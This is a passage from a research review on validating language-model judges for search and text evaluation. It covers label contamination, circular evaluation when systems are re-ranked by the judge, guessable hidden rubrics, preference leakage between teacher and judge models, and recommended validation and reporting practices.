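Developers can also fit a judge to a benchmark's labels without training on any of its text, by repeatedly choosing training data or prompts according to the judge's score on that benchmark. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues filtered their dataset further and raised the larger model's score to 96.8. They decided not to release the improved models yet, partly because they could not tell whether the higher scores reflected overfitting to RewardBench.

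### How much do the null results show?

A test that finds no inflation is convincing only if it could have detected inflation. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) illustrates this problem in a related task, extracting facts from documents. It compared accuracy on 27 news and media documents published after the models' training cutoffs with accuracy on the full corpus. GPT-5 scored 86.7% on the new documents and 80.0% overall, Claude scored 88.9% and 80.3%, and Gemini scored 85.2% and 74.5%.

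None of the models did worse on documents it could not have seen, which is evidence against a large benefit from memorisation. But not having seen a document can't make a model more accurate, so any improvement on the new documents must be due to chance or to those documents being easier. Either could have hidden a memorisation benefit of several percentage points.

The UMBRELA study offers a closer comparison because it used the same prompt and grading scale on five years of similar data. GPT-4o's kappa on the newest collection was at most 0.06 lower than on any other. Any inflation from leaked labels was therefore probably small, unless GPT-4o had also trained on the newest labels.

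Two studies give some evidence that leaked labels could make judges look closer to people than they are. Wei and colleagues' experiments with planted test questions showed that leaked labels can help a model, and Staudinger and colleagues found signs of contamination in two collections that researchers use to validate judges. Neither study measured how much leaked labels raised a judge's agreement with people.

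Memorised labels are unlikely to explain most of that agreement, because judges also did well on Bing's private labels and on the new sentences that Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected for rating sentiment and toxicity. However, these results don't show that a kappa from Robust04 or DL20 is accurate. Memorised labels could still add 0.05 or 0.10 to the kappa of a judge with real ability, and most of the comparisons so far would have missed an effect of that size.

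### Fresh labels on new topics

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this problem "Test Set Leak" and list it among the recurring faults of evaluation by language models. A search system that contains a contaminated model can look better than it is. When researchers validate a judge on a collection it was trained on, memorisation can also make it appear to agree with people more than it does. Dietz and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to train a judge on relevance labels, but then the validation has to use other labels.

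Their main remedy is to collect new human judgements on new topics. If the judge agrees with people less on these than on the old collection, it may have memorised the old labels. New documents for old topics would be a weaker test, because a judge could have learned from the old labels what a topic's assessor wanted (for example, that telescope repairs don't count) and could apply this to documents it has never seen.

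A drop on new topics can also mean that the topics are harder. To allow for this, a researcher can have a second group of people judge both sets and subtract the drop in their agreement with the original assessors:

inflation = (judge's κ on old − judge's κ on new) − (people's κ on old − people's κ on new)

Suppose the judge's kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.48 on the new topics, and the second group's falls from 0.55 to 0.52. The new topics are slightly harder for people too, which accounts for 0.03 of the judge's 0.12 drop and leaves an estimated inflation of 0.09. This assumes that harder topics affect people and the judge equally, which may not be true.

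Dietz and colleagues also report that on the 60 best systems at TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, UMBRELA's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with the human ranking, slightly lower than on the earlier collections. Systems that use an LLM judge themselves would cause a separate problem, but few of these did. The small drop is hard to attribute to the topics being new, because some of the track's assessors had seen UMBRELA's grades and because rankings are weak evidence about individual labels.

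New labels stay fresh only while models can't access them. Dietz and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation keep some topics hidden. A training cutoff isn't enough if the judge can search the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* tested search agents on three question-answering benchmarks and found that, for about 3% of the questions, the agents came across the dataset with its correct answers on Hugging Face. Their accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

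Some researchers use cheaper alternatives to collecting new labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) selects benchmarks that came out at most a month before the base model, which leaves little time for them to enter its pretraining data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on the validation portions of existing datasets, because developers normally leave these out of training. This protects against deliberate training, but a web crawler may collect the validation portions along with the rest. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* includes a new dataset of queries that its models had not seen in pretraining.

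Checking one judge takes far fewer new labels than building a collection. With a kappa of around 0.50 and equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, about 2,300 labels in each set would measure the drop in the judge's kappa with a margin of error of 0.05. The TREC-8 assessors judged roughly 120 documents an hour, so at their pace the new set would take about 19 hours to label. Having a second group judge both sets would triple the work. The labels would also need to cover many topics, because a judge tends to make similar errors on documents about the same topic.

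## What if the systems being judged have learned the criteria too?

A public guideline can enter the training data of the systems being scored as easily as the judge's. People who run websites read Google's rating manual to learn how to make a good page. A chat model trained on a rubric can likewise write answers that fit it.

It can be entirely fair for a system to score higher because it has learned the judging criteria. If a search system has learned TREC's relevance scale and therefore ranks passages with exact answers first, someone who asks whether goldfish grow finds out sooner. Following the published criteria has made the system more useful, so its higher score reflects a real improvement.

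The score becomes misleading when a system matches something that the judge rewards but users don't value. For example, a system that favoured irrelevant passages that begin with the query would tend to score better with Yu and colleagues' small judges without being more useful.

An evaluation is circular when the same signal shapes both the system and the judge. Researchers can find out how much of a higher score is due to this circularity by checking whether new human labels show the same improvement.

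### Re-ranking search results with the judge

A judge that grades passages can also re-rank a search system's results by moving the passages with the highest grades to the top. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) simulated using UMBRELA this way on every search system in TREC's 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track, where systems find documents and write an answer from them. The simulation sorted each system's results by the grades UMBRELA had given during the track, then scored the new rankings twice, once with human labels and once with the same UMBRELA grades. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes the simulation in detail.

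By the human labels, re-ranking consistently improved the systems, so UMBRELA was a useful component. But it became a worse judge of which system was best. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if half the pairs are in the opposite order, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Sixty systems make 1,770 pairs, so a tau of 0.84 means that the rankings from people and UMBRELA put 8% of the pairs, or about 140, in opposite orders. A tau of 0.63 means that about 330 pairs are in opposite orders.

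| Systems compared | Tau with original results | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The 0.44 for the top 20 should be compared with 0.51 rather than 0.84, because UMBRELA was already poor at ordering the best systems. Re-ranking made its ordering only slightly worse. The −0.40 for the top five is based on just ten pairs, seven of them in the opposite order.

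Re-ranking also makes the systems more alike, which would lower tau even without circularity. People had judged only 27 queries, and a second group of assessors might well have ordered such similar systems differently.

The scores are clearer evidence. After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG by UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. Someone reading only UMBRELA's scores would conclude that search was almost solved, but those scores are high because nDCG compares a ranking with the best possible order according to the labels, and UMBRELA's grades had just determined the ranking.

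Two submissions to the track, both from the team WaterlooClarke, show the fair case and the misleading one. In one, the team re-ranked the track's baseline results with a published judging prompt. This moved the baseline up under both sets of labels, from 9th to 4th with the human labels and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA's.

The team designed the other run to exploit the automatic evaluation. They pooled results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best results in pairs. The run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades but 28th by human labels. GPT-4o graded the results with a prompt published by Faggioli and colleagues rather than UMBRELA's, so a system can benefit from circularity without using the judge's exact prompt.

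### Predictable secrets

Organisers can try to prevent this by hiding the criteria. But a hidden rubric offers no protection if a model can guess what is in it, a problem Dietz, Zendel and colleagues call "Predictable Secrets". A private rubric based on a public guideline is likely to have this weakness, because a system that has learned the guideline can work out much of the rubric.

Guessability can be measured by giving a model only the query, having it write its own list of criteria, and counting how many of the hidden ones the list covers:

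guessability = hidden criteria covered by the guesses / all hidden criteria

If a hidden rubric has 15 criteria and the guesses cover nine, its guessability is 60%. A guess does not have to match a criterion word for word, because an answer written to satisfy one criterion can also satisfy a related one.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from reports about lawsuits against Bayer. The hidden rubric was a list of nuggets, facts that a good report should contain, each written as a question with its answers. Their system, Crucible, writes its own nuggets from the documents it retrieves, then finds sentences that address them. One of its nuggets was the question of how many cases over the weedkiller Roundup Bayer had lost. The sentence it found for this nugget also explained what the lawsuits alleged, which was one of the hidden nuggets. Crucible also wrote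 a nugget that directly matched a hidden one, on how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff.

Crucible wrote its reports for a 2024 TREC task with 19 requests, where assessors had written the nuggets without help from a model. The judge, AutoARGUE, used Llama 3.3 70B, the same model Crucible used, to check each sentence for nuggets and verify its citation.

The researchers gave Crucible the hidden nuggets to simulate perfect guessing. This raised its nugget recall, the share of hidden nuggets its reports covered, by 44% to 59%. If these are relative gains, like the others in the study, then with its own guesses Crucible had reached about 63% to 69% of the recall it had with the real list. When the researchers also removed every sentence that failed AutoARGUE's checks, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

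Guessing what a reader wants to know is part of writing a good report, so a system may deserve some of its high nugget score. But 10 to 20 nuggets are only a sample of what makes a report good, and a system that aims at them may neglect the rest. The researchers compared two reports on the Bayer request, one by the basic system and one by the version with inside knowledge. They could not agree on which had more relevant facts, though one of them found the second report's citations more faithful. One pair of reports is too little evidence to tell how much of the gain was real.

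Results from two TREC 2025 tracks provide more evidence. In one, an automatic judge scored how well citations supported the text. Removing sentences that failed the judge's citation check raised the score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the researchers' approaches all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the other, people checked the citations, and different approaches scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The scores aren't directly comparable because the tracks and measures differ, but they varied much more between approaches when people checked the citations.

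Many developers now have a model write a rubric and people edit it, so a system built on a similar model is likely to guess much of the rubric without anyone cheating. But some rubrics may be harder to guess. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that its method for writing nuggets automatically withstood an attack by Crucible when the nuggets were tied to specific documents and came from a different model family (Claude instead of Llama).

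### Preference leakage

A system can also pick up a judge's preferences without seeing any criteria. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model, or a relative of it, later acts as the judge, it may favour the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and distinguished three relationships between the model that writes the training data and the judge:

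- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because it is a fine-tuned version or trained on the other's answers.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used versions not yet tuned for chat, so that answers from other models would not interfere. These student models then competed in pairs on two public sets of questions, with the larger models as judges.

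The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the one it gets from the rival's teacher. For one student, it simplifies to:

score = (win rate from own teacher − win rate from rival's teacher) / (sum of the two win rates)

The researchers averaged this over the two students in a pair. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, which would result if each teacher gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other teacher gave that student 38%. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4%, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1%. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% respectively.

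A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges were fair. The measure depends on the two judges disagreeing, so any preference that GPT-4o and Llama share cancels out. The experiment had no human labels to reveal a shared bias.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship for Mistral students in the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, which had shown strong leakage.

| Model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
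|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family as the judge, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family as the judge, different series | 2.8% |

Passing the data through an intermediate model barely reduced leakage, which matters because developers may not know where their synthetic data originally came from. Leakage grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

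The students seem to have learned their teacher's style more than its criteria. When the researchers trained students on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of on its own answers, the score fell to 5.2%, although those choices express the teacher's preferences more directly. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier told three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy.

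Li and colleagues also tested remedies on human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of the judge, GPT-4. They measured bias as how much more often the judge wrongly chose the student than wrongly rejected it. This bias was 17.8 points without any remedy and 18.3 with instructions in the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6, and adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

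The effect on real leaderboards is less clear. AlpacaEval, which uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did. Li and colleagues attribute this to preference leakage, but an average difference of about one place across three models is weak evidence.

### Why a judge from another company may not be independent

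Using a judge from a different company avoids the most direct forms of preference leakage. But the judge and the candidate may still make the same errors, because most developers train on the same web pages. If Common Crawl includes an old edition of Google's manual, judges and candidates from several companies could all learn the same outdated rule.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did accurate models, even after the researchers accounted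 for company.

Models from different companies can also behave alike. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Shared web data is only one possible reason for such agreement. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, especially for accurate models, because two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as making the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between chat models and judges built specifically to make decisions, but could not isolate the cause either.

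*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers without a reference answer. The researchers measured the similarity between judge and candidate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, using a formula like Cohen's kappa that corrects for the accuracy of both models. Similarity correlated with score for all nine judges, at between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the candidate's accuracy.

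One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Shared errors also make a panel of judges less informative than it looks. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging this many independent judges:

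independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as 2.7 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this dependence on several sets of human preferences. The judges' errors remained dependent across 73 alternative panels, which varied in prompt style, model family, provider and training seed. More accurate judges were not necessarily more independent.

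### Does the judge set a ceiling?

Soboroff, who works at NIST, makes a more general objection. An evaluation compares a system's output with an answer key, so the highest possible score goes to a system that reproduces the key. If a model wrote the key, no system can score higher than that model. A better system must sometimes disagree with the key, and it loses points whenever it does.

Suppose a judge labels passages as relevant or not and is right 90% of the time. The table shows how often five systems would agree with it.

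| System | True accuracy | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the judge | 90% | 100% |
| Repeats all the judge's errors and makes some of its own | 85% | 95% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| Makes errors independently of the judge | 95% | 86% |
| Makes errors independently of the judge | 85% | 78% |

The perfect system scores lower than one that is right only 85% of the time but shares the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this tendency in practice when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

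The last two rows support a partial reply to Soboroff. Both systems score below the judge's copy, but the more accurate one still scores higher than the other, even though it is also more accurate than the judge. An imperfect judge can therefore rank systems correctly if their errors are unrelated to its own. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues take roughly this position, accepting that a judge can be valid for systems that don't contain it.

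That condition is becoming harder to meet. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a spiral in which researchers validate a judge on existing systems, developers then build the judge into new systems because it improves them, and the earlier validation no longer applies. Using several judges or varying the prompt may not help for long, since developers can build those into their systems too, as *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out.

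Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also limit how good a system can be measured to be. A search system that is better than the assessors will lose points for disagreeing with them. He accepts that limit because search systems are meant to serve people, not to satisfy a particular version of GPT.

He also allows an exception for a judge that has information the systems lack, such as human judgements on the test topics. A hidden rubric can give a judge the same kind of advantage, but only while the systems can't predict it.

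Researchers can use some human labels to correct a judge's errors. However, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 human labels without a judge would still take at least 500 with such a judge.

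## How should a chat model be chosen, tested and reported as an evaluator?

A researcher who finds that a judge has memorised a guideline has to decide whether that is a fault. Opinions differ, because human assessors are supposed to know the guideline too.

### Is it a defect to know the guideline?

Training helps human assessors apply a guideline. In Tai and Li's example, coders who had trained together agreed far more often than people who had only the released codebook. Some developers prepare judges in the same way. Prometheus, for example, is an open-weight model tuned to score by detailed rubrics. But such tuning doesn't guarantee a good judge. Of the seven judges that Murugadoss and colleagues gave a full rubric, Prometheus 2 had the lowest correlation with human ratings.

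Casanova and colleagues found a link between familiarity with a definition and accurate labelling, which also suggests that prior knowledge helps. The link was strongest when the prompt contained four labelled examples, with a partial correlation of +0.62. They suggest measuring this familiarity before a large annotation job. This needs only the definition and a few prompts, so it is an easy way to shortlist judges.

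The same knowledge causes problems when the rule has changed, and it undermines claims of zero-shot ability. If a model has trained on a guideline and hundreds of articles about it, a researcher can claim that it applies the scale well when given a four-line prompt, but not that it learned the scale from that prompt.

A judge may do well on a famous task such as rating TREC passages partly because it has learned TREC's scale, so its results there are weak evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar scale. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that researchers often assume earlier studies have validated a judge and move it to new tasks without testing it again.

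*NormasTCU* (2026) shows that results can be uneven on a new collection, here a specialised one in Brazilian Portuguese. The judge's labels were adequate for comparing search systems on measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, such as nDCG@10, but inadequate for comparing the share of relevant documents among the first ten results.

Whether a judge's knowledge of a guideline is a defect depends on what the researchers want to show. A judge that has memorised TREC's scale can grade new passages by that scale, but it is a poor choice for studying whether models can learn a grading scale from a prompt.

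### A validation procedure

The table lists six steps in order, with rough estimates of the resources each requires. The labelling times are based on short documents and the TREC-8 assessors' pace of about 120 documents an hour. Long reports or medical conversations would take much longer.

| Step | Main cost | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what is public about the task, and since when | A few hours of searching | Treating a well-known task as new to the judge |
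| 2. Compare those dates with the judge's training | Minutes | Validating on labels the judge may have seen |
| 3. Collect fresh labels | 3 to 4 hours for 400 documents | Agreement that comes from recall, and scores that are too high or too low |
| 4. Test the prompt | About 5 hours for 600 more labels | Applying a rule other than the one in the prompt |
| 5. Fix the model version | 20 to 100 items to re-score at each change | Scores that move because the model changed |
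| 6. Report all of it | Half a day | Claims that readers cannot check |

Model calls add little to these costs. Sunkavalli paid about 460 US dollars for 110,571 calls, or about 0.4 cents each. Judges that write out long reasoning cost more.

The list in the first step should cover the guideline, any rubric based on it, the texts and the labels, including old editions, appendices and other people's judge prompts. In the second step, the model's release date is safer to use than its stated training cutoff, because developers may add newer material when they tune the model after pretraining.

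Asking the judge what it has seen cannot replace checking dates. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and also asked whether they recognised papers from the titles. Claude Opus 4.6 reported recognising papers that first appeared months after its release. Of the papers that had already been decided, it reported recognising 11 and accepted all of them, when five acceptances were expected. It may have remembered the decisions, or it may be more likely to report recognising a paper that looks strong.

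Facts that a model cannot infer are more informative. Given only the titles, Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 decided papers and never gave a wrong name.

### Collecting and using fresh labels

The surest way to test a judge on labels it has not seen is to run it before the labels exist. Guo had the models score ICLR 2027 submissions during review, with web access off, and registered the planned tests in advance. On 16 December 2026, Guo will compare the scores with the conference's decisions.

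Most researchers will have to pay people to label responses instead. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models comply with research integrity norms, three people labelled 1,000 responses using the same rubric as the judges, with 200 responses for each of five ways of framing the request. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of the three on 90.8% of the valid cases (kappa 0.857). Agreement was lowest on covert requests, which an overall average would not have shown.

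A smaller sample is enough for a rougher check. With 400 labels, the margin of error on kappa is about 0.08 if half the documents are relevant and kappa is around 0.50. Chehbouni and colleagues advise including hard cases as well as a random sample when developing a judge. The researcher should analyse the two separately, because only the random sample shows how the judge will do on the whole collection.

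Correlation alone is a poor basis for choosing between judges. In Sunkavalli's study, all 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Portuguese essays, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues use correlation only as a first screen. They then compare each judge's kappa with the average kappa among human annotators, and call a judge human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of that average. A kappa far above the average also falls outside this range, and on public data it would be a reason to look for leaked labels.

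*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends comparing the judge with a simple predictor based on the words in a text. If the predictor agrees with people almost as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement is weak evidence that it applied the rubric.

### Testing the prompt and fixing the version

The researcher runs the prompt tests first without the rubric and then with one of its rules altered. The 600 labels in the table would cover 300 documents under the altered rule and 300 under an invented guideline. A continuation probe is optional because it can show only exposure.

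Trying several reasonable definitions is also worthwhile. In Casanova and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on comments from Fox News ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition in the prompt. The choice of model made a difference of only about 5% on average.

Each of these results applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. Guo compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen submissions and found that the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points. The share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 submissions. Telling the Opus models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap between them, which grew from 68 to 79 points on a smaller set of papers.

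The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 submissions. A researcher who only wants a ranking may therefore be able to tolerate a version change that would invalidate a pass mark. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, so a study lasting several months could easily span more than one.

Sunkavalli tested whether such changes can be detected by scoring the same essays with both the old and new versions. Twenty essays were usually enough to reveal four of the five version changes, including one of 133 points. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect. Re-scoring doesn't help if the provider withdraws the old version, as happened with one judge during the study. Researchers can avoid that risk by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy.

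### Correcting the judge's average with human labels

Even a judge that passes these tests may be too generous or too strict on average. Prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a small sample that people have labelled:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all items + (people's mean on the sample − judge's mean on the sample)

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers a mean score of 0.80. On a random sample of 200 of those answers, the judge's mean is 0.78 and the mean from human labels is 0.70. The judge scored the sample 0.08 too high on average, so the corrected mean for the full set is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. This is slightly higher than the human mean of 0.70 because the judge's scores suggest that the sample contained slightly worse answers than the full set.

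The judge's scores make the estimate slightly more precise. Suppose each score is a pass (1) or a fail (0), and among the 200 answers the judge passes 24 that people fail and fails 8 that people pass. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.055, compared with 0.064 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 270 human labels. The judge and the people disagree on 16% of the answers in this example. If they disagreed on more than about 21%, this formula would be less precise than ignoring the judge.

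The correction fails if the judge has memorised the 200 labels. It might then give the sample a mean of 0.71, almost the same as the people's 0.70, and the corrected mean would be 0.79. The judge still overrates the other answers as much as before, because it has no labels to recall for them, but the sample no longer shows this.

The wrong estimate would also look more trustworthy. If the judge differed from people on only two of the 200 answers, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.016, and the interval would exclude 0.72. The labels must therefore be fresh, and the 200 answers must be a random sample of the 10,000. The researcher also can't use these answers to improve the prompt beforehand, because that too would fit the judge to the sample.

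Individual scores can still be wrong after a judge's average is corrected. Sunkavalli tried a related method, which subtracts a judge's average error from each of its scores. When that error was estimated from 10 human-scored essays, the typical difference between the judge's scores and the human scores fell from 191 points to 167. With 100 essays, it fell only to 160.

The consequences were clearest at a pass mark of 600, where Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of all essays.

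### Fixing the rubric too

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system that keeps the interpretation of the rubric constant as well. A model turns a human rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The system stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence that the software can check. Finally, a formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the marks to the human scale.

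On a set of student essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores was 0.46 when it scored directly and 0.71 with RULERS, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. Applying the same kind of conversion to the direct scores raised agreement only to 0.54, so most of the gain came from RULERS' earlier stages. The gain was much smaller on summaries, where agreement was 0.33 with direct scoring, 0.37 with the conversion added and 0.40 with RULERS. When two Llama models were the judges, a simpler checklist method did better than RULERS on the summaries.

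RULERS also gave fairly stable agreement when Hong and colleagues reworded the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. Stability is desirable, but a judge that scored from memory and ignored the rubric would also be stable. Researchers who report that rewording the rubric has little effect on a judge's scores should also report whether the scores change when the rubric's meaning does.

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* similarly recommends that, when answers are judged by nuggets, people define and verify the nuggets and the model only check which ones an answer contains. This leaves the judge less room to apply its own standard, as long as a model didn't write the nuggets.

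### Private or public rubrics?

Publishing a rubric lets others repeat the evaluation and see what the scores mean, but later models can also train on the rubric. Hong and colleagues warn that an evaluator may be easier to exploit if people can learn its scoring patterns.

Keeping the rubric secret offers only partial protection, since a system may guess much of it and a commercial provider receives it with every call. Secrecy also has a serious drawback, because outsiders can't check whether the rubric was sensible or whether the judge followed it.

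It would make sense for most studies to publish the rubric but withhold the labels, because leaked labels would make the next validation unreliable. An independent organisation could keep them, as Dietz and colleagues suggest for hidden topics.

A competition may need to keep its rubric secret so that entrants cannot tailor their work to the judge. Its organisers could publish a hash of the rubric at the start and the text at the end, so that anyone could check that it had not changed. The next round would then need new material. For leaderboards, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* recommends fresh human judgements on the current submissions in every cycle.

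### What published guidance recommends

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) advises researchers to use the same judge, prompt and settings for every system they compare, and to report all three. It also recommends using several judges and having people check a representative sample. Researchers should not use a judge just to fill gaps in existing human labels, because the scores of systems that find documents nobody has labelled would depend more on the judge, and systems would be held to different standards.

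Chehbouni and colleagues turned their recommendations into 45 questions. Researchers should give the model's version and the date they used it, the final prompts, the cost, and an open-source alternative if the model is proprietary. They should also report the other models and prompts they tried, because the best of many attempts may look good by luck. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* addresses the same problem by requiring one set of data for choosing the settings and another for confirming the result.

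*Right Order, Wrong Scale* also calls for reporting the average error, with its direction, and the full distribution of scores. A summary can miss patterns like the one in Guo's results, where the twenty models, scoring on a scale of 1 to 4, gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews.

Dietz cautions that a validation applies only to systems similar to those tested. Soboroff advises against using language models at all to create relevance judgements for TREC-style evaluations.

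This guidance largely neglects contamination. None of Chehbouni and colleagues' 45 questions asks whether the judge might have trained on the criteria or the labels. A researcher could cover this by adding a few facts to the report:

- when the guideline and the labels became public, and when the judge was released
- whether the judge could search the web
- how often it followed an altered rule, and how often it followed an invented one
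- who made the validation labels, when, and whether anyone has published them

In the checklist in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to validate a judge on a public benchmark if one covers the criterion, and to collect new labels only if none does. This saves money and makes studies easier to compare, but it could make the problem worse, because a judge is more likely to have seen the labels of a public benchmark than any others.

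### How far papers follow the advice

Yang and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, 46% of the papers used an LLM judge and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% explicitly compared the two. Over the whole period, 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge (37.4%) reported such a comparison. Researchers checked 90 papers by hand and agreed with the model about whether the paper had validated its judge in 88.9% of them.

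Cost doesn't explain all the missing comparisons. In 179 papers, the researchers used both human evaluators and a model judge but didn't compare them. In about three quarters of these, the humans and the judge shared at least one criterion, so the researchers could probably have compared them without new labels.

Where papers reported a comparison, the results depended on the criterion. In a sample of 70 papers, median correlations were moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. Yang and colleagues did not record whether the human labels were newly collected, so the share of papers whose validation rules out memorised labels is probably well below 37%.
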